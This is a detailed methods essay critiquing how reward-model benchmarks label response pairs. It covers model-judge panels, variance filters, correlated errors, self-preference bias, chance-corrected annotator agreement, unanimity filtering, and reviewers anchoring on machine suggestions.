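Chan and colleagues chose the Borda count because evaluators may use the five-point scale differently, which makes averages of their scores misleading. But the variance filter uses the raw scores, so it has the same problem.

Suppose that four lenient evaluators give one response a 5 and another a 4, while four strict evaluators give the same responses a 2 and a 1. All eight rank the first response above the second and differ only in how they use the scale. But each response's scores have a variance of 2.25, so with a threshold of 1 the filter drops both responses.

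The simplest fix is to calculate the variance of the ranks. In the worked example, r2 has ranks of 2, 1 and 4, with a variance of 1.56, while the variances for the other responses are all below 0.7. A threshold of 1 would still remove r2, but it would keep both responses in the lenient-and-strict case. The builders could also standardise each evaluator's scores before comparing them.

Filtering by raw variance is also more likely to drop responses of medium quality, even before the algorithm picks the top and bottom of what remains. If a response has a mean score of m on a scale from 1 to 5, its variance can't exceed (5 − m)(m − 1). This limit is 4 for a mean of 3 but only 1.75 for a mean of 4.5, because a response can't average 4.5 unless most evaluators give it a high score.

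### Ties

Eight responses can't all get different scores on a five-point scale, so every evaluator must give at least one tie. The correct answer probably makes ties more common by pushing scores towards the ends of the scale. The published algorithm ranks each response by its position in the sorted list, so tied responses get different ranks, but Chan and colleagues don't say how they order them.

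The handling of ties could change the Borda counts a lot. Suppose that every evaluator gives five correct responses a 5 and three wrong ones a 1, and that the sorting program leaves tied responses in their original order. The first correct response on the list gets seven points from each evaluator and the fifth gets three, so their Borda counts are 56 and 24, even though no evaluator preferred one to the other. The usual remedy is to share the points equally among tied responses, which would give all five a count of 40.

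The label would still be right in this case, since a correct response beats a wrong one. But if the list always has the same order, the first model on it will write an unusually large share of the chosen responses, and a reward model could score well by recognising that model's style. Publishing which model wrote each response would let users check for this.

### Extremes and hard cases

After selection, the chosen responses mostly score 4 to 5 and the rejected ones 1 to 2. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that the chosen responses are better, but the evidence is weak. The algorithm picks responses from opposite ends of the ranking, and the scores come from the same panel that made the labels, so the gap would look the same even if the panel had been wrong.

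Pairing the best and worst responses makes the labels more reliable but the pairs easier to judge. In the worked example, pairing r3 with r4 would make a harder comparison. But only two of the three evaluators prefer r3, so the label would be less certain and a person would have to check it more carefully.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether the sources cited in a long report were relevant and whether they supported its claims, and kept the cases on which the models disagreed. The models were unanimous on 870 of 1,248 decisions. A person reviewed those and settled the other 378. In 44% of the split cases only one model dissented, which would have counted as near-agreement under a majority vote. No single model reliably matched the person's decisions on the split cases, and on relevance the models agreed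 with the person between 38% and 85% of the time.

These split cases often best separated good judges from bad ones. Leung and colleagues scored eight judges with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a judge accepts most good citations and few bad ones. On relevance, all eight did worse on the split cases than on the full set. GPT-5-mini fell from 0.91 to 0.83, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.70 to 0.42. Results on factual support were mixed, and three judges improved. A variance filter would have removed many of the split cases and much of the difference between GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

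### Shared errors

A panel of eight sounds much more reliable than one judge, but that depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Let ρ be the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if the judges always fail on the same pairs. If v is the variance of a single judge's errors, the variance of the average over n judges is:

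(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For m independent judges, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With eight judges and ρ = 0.5, this is 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8. Doubling the panel to sixteen raises it only to 1.9, and it can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2, however many judges are added.

Several teams have measured ρ for real panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared a panel of small open models with three of the strongest commercial models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). *SynthAVE* (2026) covers 21 model-prompt combinations that check labels for online shopping.

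| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models | RewardBench pairs | 0.44 | 2.0 | Kohli |
| 9 models | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| 5 open models, two prompts each | RewardBench 2 pairs | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 3 leading commercial models | RewardBench 2 pairs | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
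| 21 model and prompt combinations | Shopping labels | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |

For the same reason, unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For the sentence task, Kohli had 100 human labels per item and treated the majority label as correct. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. People also share errors, but less so. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six independent votes.

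Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But Kohli found only a small difference, and each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Better models may share even more of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' three commercial judges were right about 92% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Asking for written reasoning didn't help, and raised the correlation in Kohli's panel from 0.39 to 0.46.

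But low correlation alone does not make a panel good, because adding independent but weaker judges can make the labels worse. When Hossain and colleagues combined six commercial judges with five open ones, the panel had 3.8 effective votes, and its majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs. The three commercial judges had only 1.4 effective votes but reached 93.3%.

Nobody has published the error correlation of the HKUST panel. The measurements above all involve text, and the judges on preference pairs had no answer key. If the HKUST panel's correlation is between 0.21 and 0.56, its eight votes are equivalent to between 1.6 and 3.2 independent votes. Giving the evaluators an answer key should reduce errors, but the remaining ones may be more widely shared, since a wrong key affects every evaluator. At least six of the eight evaluators also use a Qwen language model. Chan and colleagues could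 measure the correlation by comparing each evaluator's scores with human labels. In Kohli's data, the estimate settled after about 200 items. The sample should include responses that the variance filter dropped, because the filter changes how often the evaluators appear to agree.

### Self-preference

A judge may also rate its own responses too highly. This is hard to measure, because a strong model's responses may really be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) separated self-preference from quality for image captions. Twelve multimodal models each described 4,500 images and rated all the captions. The team averaged the scores for every combination of judge and writer, then adjusted the averages for how strict each judge was and how good each writer's captions were. The adjusted averages show how a model's rating of its own captions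 compares with the ratings other models gave them.

All twelve models rated their own captions more highly than this comparison would predict. Without self-preference, about half should have rated them lower. InternVL2.5-8B showed the largest effect. Two other sizes of the same model wrote responses for the HKUST benchmark, and its successor, InternVL3-78B, was one of the evaluators. Koyama and colleagues also found that models favoured others in their family, particularly among the LLaVA models. Self-preference appeared both with and without human-written reference captions, so a reference answer doesn't remove the bias when many answers are acceptable.

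*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models often favoured their own responses as much as weaker models did, or more. The study had 20 models choose between text responses of nearly equal quality. It counted how often each model picked its own response, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include that model's responses. Judging each quality separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Judges using the HKUST prompt also rate qualities separately, but they then give an overall score. A weakness of the study is that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which responses were equally good. When three experts checked difficult cases, they agreed with the models on 79.8% of pairs.

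*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely language models respond on matters involving children, uses three models as judges and also tests those models. It found no strong pattern of judges giving lower failure rates to models from their own family.

In the HKUST benchmark, Qwen-Omni-7B and Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct both wrote responses and evaluated them, although Chan and colleagues describe the evaluators as a different set of models, chosen to reduce bias towards particular models. If Qwen-Omni-7B gave its own response a 5 and the other seven evaluators gave it a 2, the variance of the scores would be 0.98, and the response would pass a threshold of 1.

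Self-preference probably has little effect on the labels. One evaluator can give a response at most seven of its 56 possible points, and a wrong response is hard to defend when the correct answer is known. Self-preference is more likely to determine which of several correct responses becomes the chosen one. Leaving out each evaluator's score for its own response and averaging the ranks from the other seven would avoid the problem without any new ratings. A shared preference among the Qwen-based evaluators for Qwen responses, which make up most of the pool, would be harder to detect. These evaluators would agree with one another, so the variance would stay low, and they hold at least three quarters of the votes.

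### Testing the models that made the labels

At least five of the eight HKUST evaluators are later ranked on the benchmark themselves. If a model's preferences or mistakes influenced the labels, it will tend to agree with them and score higher than it should.

The published scores show no sign of a large advantage for models on the panel. InternVL3-78B, which was on the panel, is right on 78.8% of pairs, compared with 78.2% for InternVL3-38B, which wasn't. The size difference between the two models could easily explain that gap. Among the open omni-modal models with 7 billion parameters, Ola-7B, which was not on the panel, scores slightly higher than Qwen-Omni-7B. The two best judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, weren't on the panel either. These comparisons can't rule out a small advantage, because the models differ in other ways.

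Leung and colleagues disclose a similar overlap. Two of the eight judges they tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had helped to label the citations. GPT-5-mini came first on one task, relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the other, factual support. They argue that the overlap doesn't explain their findings, partly because a person settled the cases where the labellers split. On those cases GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini, which had not been a labeller, led on factual support. That change of leader may be chance, because all eight judges' margins of error on factual support overlapped in the full set.

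A more direct test is to remove one evaluator's scores, run the algorithm again and count how many pairs change. If few change, that evaluator had little influence over its own result. For the HKUST benchmark, this would require only the stored scores and human checks of any new pairs.

### Other ways to combine votes

More elaborate voting rules do little to correct shared errors. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone and uses them to infer the labels. He also tried weighting the judges by their accuracy on items with known answers. On RewardBench, both methods matched a simple majority vote at 92.7%, below the best single judge's 95.5%. On the sentence task, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the majority, probably because shared errors raised its estimates of the judges' accuracy.

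*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger loss from voting. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting offers no way to tell which one. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The panel in *SynthAVE* did beat every individual judge, and *CAREBench* found that a panel's labels matched people's better when its weights were tuned to human labels than when they were equal. A builder can't know in advance whether a panel will beat its best member, so it makes sense to label a sample by hand and compare the two. Finding the best member requires known labels anyway.

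Hossain and colleagues tested rules designed for correlated judges. One gives less weight to agreement among judges whose errors tend to coincide. Another identifies a group of judges with a common weakness, such as strong position bias, and counts only the support from outside that group. The researchers reversed the reference labels on 20% of pairs, choosing ones where judges with strong position bias already favoured the wrong response. They then used each rule to select the 969 most trustworthy pairs out of 2,000. Keeping the pairs with the largest majorities gave labels that were right 79.1% of the time. Counting support from outside the biased group raised this to 81.4%, but giving less weight to correlated agreement lowered it to 75.8%. When errors were mostly specific to individual judges, neither rule beat keeping the largest majorities. They also trained a program to pick a rule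 using about 100 human-labelled examples, and it chose plain majority voting on each of eight sets of factual claims.

For questions like those in the HKUST benchmark, much of the voting may be unnecessary. Most have a short answer, such as a letter or a yes or no, so a program could extract the answer from each response, and the answer key could determine which response is correct, as it does in VURB. The panel would then judge only the reasoning and the responses whose answer the program couldn't extract, and evaluators could no longer rank a wrong answer above a right one because they prefer its style.

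## Labelling response pairs with people

An answer key can only show whether a response picked the right option, so benchmark builders ask people to judge whether its reasoning is sound or which of two pictures fits a prompt better. The builders have to decide who the annotators are, how many judge each pair, what the annotators see, which scale they use and how to handle disagreements. The way disagreements are handled can halve the size of a benchmark and affects how reliable the labels appear.

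### Who judges, and what they see

The right annotators depend on the question. Most people can count the figures in a picture, but ranking three compounds by acidity takes a chemist. For MMRB1, Yasunaga and colleagues recruited experts in mathematics and in each of 30 college subjects through the annotation company Surge AI, at $250 an hour. Hu and colleagues used professional annotators from the same company for MMRB2, at $85 an hour. Jin and colleagues labelled the CASIA benchmark themselves, with three PhD students from the author team doing the work. Authors understand the task well, but they know what they hope the benchmark will show, and three colleagues may have similar tastes.

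All three teams collected three judgements per item, the smallest number that lets a majority outvote one person's mistake. They asked different questions, though:

| Benchmark | Question | Possible answers | What the team dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRB1, general pairs | Is each response correct, and which is better? | Yes or no; first, second or about equal | Three-way splits and ties |
| MMRB2, generated media | Which response is better? | Six or seven points from A to B | Wide spreads, near-neutral means and ties |
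| MMRB2, reasoning | Does this response's reasoning have major errors? | Five options | Responses on which annotators disagreed |
| CASIA Omni-RewardBench | Which response is better on this criterion? | A, B or equal | Invalid criteria and conflicting verdicts |

A model's reputation can bias annotators, so Hu and colleagues hid which model had produced each response. Their annotators also checked whether the prompt was correct, rated each response on a four-point scale for qualities such as faithfulness to the prompt, and wrote short reasons for their ratings. This takes longer than just picking the better response, but a reviewer can use the reasons to find out why two annotators disagreed.

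### Asking about major errors and omissions

People judged 2,421 of the 5,211 pairs in MMRB1. Existing answer keys and other automatic checks determined the labels for the rest. For the knowledge and mathematics pairs, the answer key had already shown which response had the right final answer, so the experts only had to check that response's reasoning. Yasunaga and colleagues discarded 40% of these samples because the experts found flaws. If they had relied on the answer key alone, they would have included those flawed responses in the benchmark as the chosen ones.

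Judging open-ended answers was harder. In pilot studies, some annotators marked responses as wrong over points that nobody could settle from the picture, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to focus on major, objective errors. They also told annotators to count major omissions, because a caption such as "this is a photo of a person" can be true but inadequate. The share of unanimous verdicts on correctness then rose from 61% to 75%.

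For comparisons between two responses, the rate of "non-disagreement", which the paper doesn't define, rose from 63% to 75%. The term may mean that no two annotators preferred opposite responses, which would happen 56% of the time if they chose at random among three verdicts. It can't simply mean that the annotators avoided a three-way split, because random choices would do that 78% of the time, which is higher than either reported rate.

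Part of the improvement probably came from asking an easier question. Under the new instructions, a response with a minor mistake still counts as correct, so only the preference pairs can test whether a reward model detects such mistakes.

The published instructions also mistakenly define a reasoning error, in their list of major errors, as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which describes a good response. Experts probably understood what was meant. But every annotator read the same instructions, so disagreement between annotators may not reveal the mistake.

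### Rating pairs on a scale

For MMRB2's three generative tasks, annotators chose from options ranging from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". The two middle options were for annotators who were unsure or saw a negligible difference. Hu and colleagues call this a 7-point scale, on which ratings of 5 to 7 favour A, 1 and 2 favour B, and 3 and 4 are ties. But the scale probably had six points, because they list only six options and the neutral band of 3 to 4 is centred on 3.5, the midpoint of a six-point scale.

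They dropped a pair if its highest and lowest ratings were more than 4 points apart, if its mean rating was between 3 and 4, or if the majority verdict was a tie. With six points, the rules work like this:

| Ratings | Spread | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 5 | 1 | 5.33 | Kept, A is better |
| 6, 5, 2 | 4 | 4.33 | Kept, A is better |
| 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 4.33 | Dropped, spread too wide |
| 5, 5, 1 | 4 | 3.67 | Dropped, mean too close to neutral |
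| 6, 4, 4 | 2 | 4.67 | Dropped, majority verdict is a tie |

In the second row, one annotator preferred B, but the pair stays. The spread rule applies only when two annotators pick opposite ends of the scale, so most of the dropped pairs probably failed one of the other rules.

Hu and colleagues collected about 17,700 judgements on 5,900 pairs and kept 3,000 pairs, or 51%. On the kept pairs, annotators agreed 95.6% of the time, excluding ties, and this rate was almost the same for all three tasks. If it is the average agreement between two annotators, all three annotators agreed on about 93% of the pairs and one dissented on the other 7%.

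However, the judgements were not fully independent. The company's software flagged disagreements, and reviewers compared the judgements and corrected some of them. This catches mistakes, but it can also produce agreement that people wouldn't have reached separately. Hu and colleagues don't say how many judgements changed. Storing the original judgements with the corrected ones would let users calculate agreement before and after the corrections.

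### Labelling responses one at a time

For MMRB2's reasoning task, annotators judged responses one at a time. Three people read each response that had the right answer and included reasoning, and decided whether the reasoning had major errors. A response could be the chosen response in a pair only if all three found no major errors.

Labelling responses separately can save a lot of work, because each annotator makes eight judgements for eight responses instead of the 28 needed to compare every possible pair. Hu and colleagues gave up much of this saving by using each response in only one pair. Their 1,000 pairs required unanimous human verdicts on at least 1,324 responses, made up of 1,000 chosen responses and 324 rejected ones with a correct answer but bad reasoning.

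Labelling each response separately doesn't show which of two acceptable responses is better. This method therefore suits questions of correctness better than questions of taste, where most of the interesting comparisons are between acceptable responses.

### Stating the criterion

Jin and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by specifying what annotators should compare. Under their guidelines, an annotator reads the prompt and both responses, then writes one or more sentences, each describing a quality to compare. For a poem about a photograph of two cats, one criterion is whether the first stanza vividly describes how the cats look and where they are. Three annotators then compare the responses on that criterion.

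One pair can have several criteria, and pairs of generated images have 7.6 on average, so the benchmark's 509 labels for generated images probably come from only about 70 pairs.

Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. They give the total as 38%, so both figures are shares of the original set, which must have had about 6,000 samples. Annotators still disagreed on about one in five (15 out of 77) of the samples with a valid criterion. For example, people asked to judge vividness may disagree about which poem is more vivid.

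The guidelines also make the comparisons easier, because an annotator who has already seen both responses tends to write criteria on which the two clearly differ. Writing the criteria from the prompt alone would avoid this but produce more ties.

### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which annotators give the same label. Because guessing also produces some agreement, researchers often report a chance-corrected measure, such as kappa:

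kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa is for three or more. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but also allows for missing judgements and ordered scales.

If pairs appear in random order, the better response comes first about half the time. Two annotators who answer "first" and "second" equally often would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. The 95.6% agreement in MMRB2 then gives a kappa of (0.956 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.91. If the better response came first in 90% of pairs, chance agreement would be 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

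Random order doesn't help when people label single responses, because chance agreement then depends on the share of correct responses. In MMRB1, three annotators were unanimous 75% of the time under the new instructions. When they split two to one, one of the three possible pairs of annotators still agrees, so the average agreement between two annotators was 83%. If half of the responses are correct, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.67. If 80% are correct, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.48. Under the old instructions, kappa would have been 0.48 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. The new instructions helped in either case, but without the share of correct responses it isn't clear how good the final agreement was.

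The CASIA benchmark has a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, which Jin and colleagues call substantial agreement. But Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. If the verdicts were 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% equal, an alpha of 0.701 would mean raw agreement of about 81%.

This is lower than the kappa of 0.91 for MMRB2, but Jin and colleagues' annotators weren't necessarily less careful. They could answer "equal", while the MMRB2 figure excludes ties and covers only pairs that passed the filters. Jin and colleagues also don't say whether they calculated alpha before or after discarding conflicts.

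### Majority or unanimity

With three judgements per pair, builders can accept the majority verdict or keep only the pairs on which all three annotators agree. Suppose that each annotator is right 85% of the time and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 pairs, the expected results are:

- All three are right on 614 pairs.
- Two are right and one is wrong on 325 pairs.
- One is right and two are wrong on 57 pairs.
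- All three are wrong on 3 pairs.

The majority label is right on 939 pairs, or 94%. Requiring unanimity keeps only 62% of the pairs, but 99.5% of their labels are right. It discards 325 right labels along with 57 wrong ones.

On the split pairs, the majority is right 85% of the time, no better than one annotator working alone, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the two that agree.

Builders can also ask two more people to judge each split pair and take the majority of the five judgements. The labels would then be right 94% of the time on those pairs and 97% of the time on the whole set. This would keep every pair and take about 3.8 judgements per pair on average instead of three. When the annotators are expensive experts, that may be cheaper than replacing the 38% of pairs that unanimity discards.

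### Errors that annotators share

As with a panel of models, these results depend on the annotators making different mistakes. Suppose instead that all three choose the worse response on one pair in ten, perhaps because it is longer and sounds more confident. Their errors on the other pairs are independent, and each annotator is still right on 85% of all pairs.

| | Independent errors | Same error on one pair in ten |
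|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 85% | 85% |
| Raw agreement between two annotators | 75% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 94% | 89% |
| Pairs kept by unanimity | 62% | 86% |
| Accuracy on unanimous pairs | 99.5% | 88% |

Annotators agree much more in the second case, but their labels are worse. Keeping only unanimous pairs gives slightly worse labels than taking the majority vote, because it keeps every pair with a shared error and discards some pairs that the majority labels correctly.

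Annotators can make the same errors because they have similar training, follow the same faulty instruction or use the same shortcut. Errors can also spread when annotators discuss their judgements. Builders can look for shared errors by adding pairs with known answers, including some in which the worse response is longer, more polished or more confident. If most annotators fail on the same kind of pair, the instructions need to change. Recruiting annotators from different backgrounds makes it less likely that they all make the same mistake.

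### Estimating skill and difficulty

A majority vote treats all annotators as equally good and all pairs as equally hard. The Dawid-Skene method, which Kohli tried on model judges, dates from 1979 and was designed for people. It works like this:

1. Use the majority vote as a provisional label for each item.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with the provisional labels to estimate their error rates.
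3. Recalculate the labels, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time. If the two weaker annotators vote for A and the stronger one votes for B, the odds in favour of B are (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 3.5 to 1. B has a 78% chance of being right, although the majority chose A.

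A later model called GLAD also estimates the difficulty of each item. It gives each annotator an ability a and each item an easiness b, and calculates the probability of a correct label on a two-way choice as 1 / (1 + exp(−ab)). Even a good annotator's vote therefore carries little information on a very hard item. An annotator with an ability of 3 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 57% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1.

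These methods need many judgements from each annotator, so their estimates of skill will be unreliable if a large pool of people label only a few pairs each. Shared mistakes can also skew the estimates, as they probably did with Kohli's model judges. Pairs with known answers help here too, because they measure skill directly.

All of this assumes that each pair has one right label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish four reasons for disagreement:

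- The item is hard or ambiguous for everyone.
- An annotator has a stable tendency, such as being strict or lacking expertise.
- An annotator has a passing lapse, for example from tiredness.
- Annotators interpret the item differently and would each defend their own label.

Clearer instructions can help with ambiguous items, training can reduce differences in expertise, and extra votes can outweigh lapses. These measures may not settle differences in interpretation, because no annotator has made a mistake.

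### Measuring agreement after removing disagreement

The 95.6% agreement in MMRB2 covers only the pairs that passed the filters. Hu and colleagues chose those pairs partly because the annotators agreed on them, so the figure overstates how much the annotators agreed in general.

Any two of the annotators who are independently right 85% of the time agree on 75% of all pairs, with a kappa of 0.49. If the builder keeps only unanimous pairs, agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1, though the annotators are no better than before. Three people tossing coins would agree unanimously on a quarter of the pairs, and half of those labels would be wrong despite the 100% agreement.

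The MMRB2 filters are less strict than this, but they have a similar effect. If exactly two of the three annotators had agreed on each of the 2,900 dropped pairs, average agreement across all 5,900 would be about 65%. The actual average could be higher or lower, because some of the dropped pairs may have been unanimous ties and others three-way splits. Hu and colleagues could calculate the true figure from the votes they already have.

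Builders should report agreement before any filtering or correction, because that figure shows how consistently people can make the judgement. They can then check the final labels by asking new annotators to label a sample of the remaining pairs. The new annotators had no part in selecting those pairs, so filtering does not inflate their agreement with the published labels in the same way as it inflates agreement among the original annotators. If the new annotators agree with the published labels on 95% of 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

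Franzone and colleagues ran a similar check with model judges on their legal benchmark. They rebuilt the preference pairs using labels from judges other than the main one. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and was reversed in 1.2%. The remaining 7% presumably became ties. It is useful to report reversals separately because they are a more serious problem than narrow preferences that become ties.

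### Whether to keep contested pairs

The case for removing contested pairs is that a benchmark needs defensible labels. In the example with independent errors, the majority label is wrong on 15% of split pairs but only 0.5% of unanimous ones. If people are evenly divided over two pictures, calling one better is arbitrary.

Removing pairs that people disagree about also has a drawback, because a reward model used in training has to score every response, including disputed ones. In MMRB2, ensemble filtering had already removed pairs that were easy for models, and the human filters then removed about half of the rest. The remaining pairs are hard for models but fairly clear to people. They are useful for exposing a reward model's failures, but they don't represent the full range of comparisons it will face.

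Filtering can also hide problems that a builder could have fixed. If Yasunaga and colleagues had discarded every response without a unanimous verdict in their pilot studies, they would have lost 39% of the responses and might have kept the vague instructions. Improving the instructions reduced the disagreement and gave them more usable labels.

A third option is to keep the pairs and record how many people voted for each response. Builders can then compare the votes with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a reward model's scores. Suppose six out of ten people prefer response A, and one reward model gives A a 60% probability while another gives it 95%. Both models favour A, so both count as correct when accuracy is measured. But the average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, is 0.67 for the first and 1.23 for the second. The second model is much too confident,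 and in training it would push another model hard towards a response that four people in ten voted against.

Three votes are too few to measure how divided people are on a pair. If people are evenly divided, three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, so some contested pairs will pass a unanimity filter. With ten votes, an estimated share of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and with 100 votes the margin is about 10 points. Benchmark builders could collect many votes on a small sample of pairs and use the average log loss over the whole sample, which doesn't require a precise estimate for each pair.

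The choice depends on why people disagree. Chew and colleagues studied this with 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones. But annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous items, which suggests that many of the disagreements were considered opinions rather than mistakes.

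Chew and colleagues conclude that these annotators were mostly applying their own consistent interpretations rather than making random errors about a shared truth. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because there were only four annotators and differences between items mattered almost as much as differences in how strict people were. The measure of ambiguity also came from the annotations themselves, so its link with disagreement is partly circular. Chew and colleagues also point out that two people may consistently agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same guidelines.

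When annotators disagree on a correctness pair, usually somebody has missed something, so more votes or an expert's decision should settle most cases, and builders can drop the rest without losing much. Disagreement on a preference pair may accurately reflect differences in taste, and dropping such pairs makes tastes look more uniform than they are. For both kinds of pair, publishing every vote takes almost no effort and lets users score unanimous and split pairs separately.

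## Checking machine-made labels by hand

Reviewers of machine-made labels start with answers that are probably right, so they can easily accept a wrong one. The errors they miss stay in the benchmark, so builders need to estimate how many remain as well as correct the ones they find.

### The HKUST verification stage

After a panel of models picked a chosen and a rejected response for each question, Chan and colleagues recruited graduate researchers in computer science to review every pair independently. The reviewers saw the panel's scores but were told not to assume that the highest-scoring response was the better one. They checked the responses for correctness and sound reasoning, and revised or discarded any ranking they disagreed with. Chan and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the reviewers clearly agreed and found no obvious errors.

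Reviewing every pair is more thorough than a spot check, and people can catch faults that the whole panel shares, such as a preference for long responses. But Chan and colleagues don't report how many reviewers took part, how many judged each pair, how often they agreed, how many labels they changed or how many pairs they discarded. The paper also omits the threshold for the panel's variance filter.

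Readers need the number of reviewers per pair to tell whether "clear human agreement" means two people or five. They need the agreement rate to judge whether other reviewers would reach the same verdicts, and the threshold to rebuild the benchmark or find out how many hard cases the filter removed.

The share of labels that reviewers change is useful only alongside the share of errors they catch. Suppose reviewers change 5% of the labels, all correctly. If they catch 90% of errors, the panel's error rate was 5.6%, and 0.6% of the labels are still wrong. If they catch only 40%, the panel's error rate was 12.5%, and 7.5% of the labels are still wrong. A low share of changes could therefore mean that the panel was accurate or that the reviewers trusted it too much.

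The paper gives the benchmark's size as 1,375 pairs in the text but 1,395 in a table whose rows add up to 1,375. The smaller number is almost certainly right. Ola-7B's accuracy of 74.76% corresponds to 1,028 correct pairs out of 1,375, and no whole number of pairs out of 1,395 gives that percentage. The appendix uses the larger total to calculate each category's share, so those percentages are slightly too low. The extra 20 may be pairs that the team dropped late, or a mistake in the sum.

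### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, the workers tagged 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Five people tagged each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

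When the workers saw no suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's picks first, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Workers adopted most of the suggestions even in the version that disclosed they came from an AI.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Agreement among workers rose too, with all five choosing 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. A builder who saw only the second set of results would conclude that the model was good and the task was clear. Labeling also took longer with the suggestions, partly because workers had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

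Themes are a matter of interpretation, so these results don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. Anchoring should be weaker in the HKUST benchmark, because most of its questions have a definite answer and its reviewers were more expert. It is probably strongest on pairs where both responses reach the right answer and the label depends on the quality of the reasoning.

Anchoring can also affect tasks with definite answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was attitude to AI, which participants had reported in a survey at least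 a week earlier. Sceptical people caught more errors than those favourable to automation.

The HKUST procedure has the same imbalance, because accepting the panel's ranking takes less work than revising it. Asking reviewers for a one-line reason in both cases would reduce the difference. Builders could also recruit some reviewers who are sceptical of AI.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues cite 2010 research by Fort and Sagot, which found that errors are more systematic when people correct machine suggestions than when they label from scratch. If most reviewers make the same error, they will outvote a colleague who spots it, and their agreement will make the wrong label look reliable.

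### Hiding the machine label

The most direct remedy is to hide the machine's label until the reviewer has made a decision. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' characteristics from text in several languages, uses this order. For a pair of responses, it could work like this:

1. Show the responses in random order, without the panel's scores or the names of the models that wrote them.
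2. Ask the reviewer to pick the better response, or to say that the pair is unusable.
3. Reveal the panel's label and its reasons, and let the reviewer reconsider.
4. Save both decisions.

The third step is worth keeping because models catch cases that people miss. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators working through more than 10,000 items found only about half of the cases for most labels. For example, the model, unlike the annotators, connected the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" with vegetarianism. These figures probably exaggerate how much people miss, because they come from items selected for disagreement between people and the model. Saving both decisions would show how often reviewers switch to the model's answer and let someone check whether the model's reasons justified the switch.

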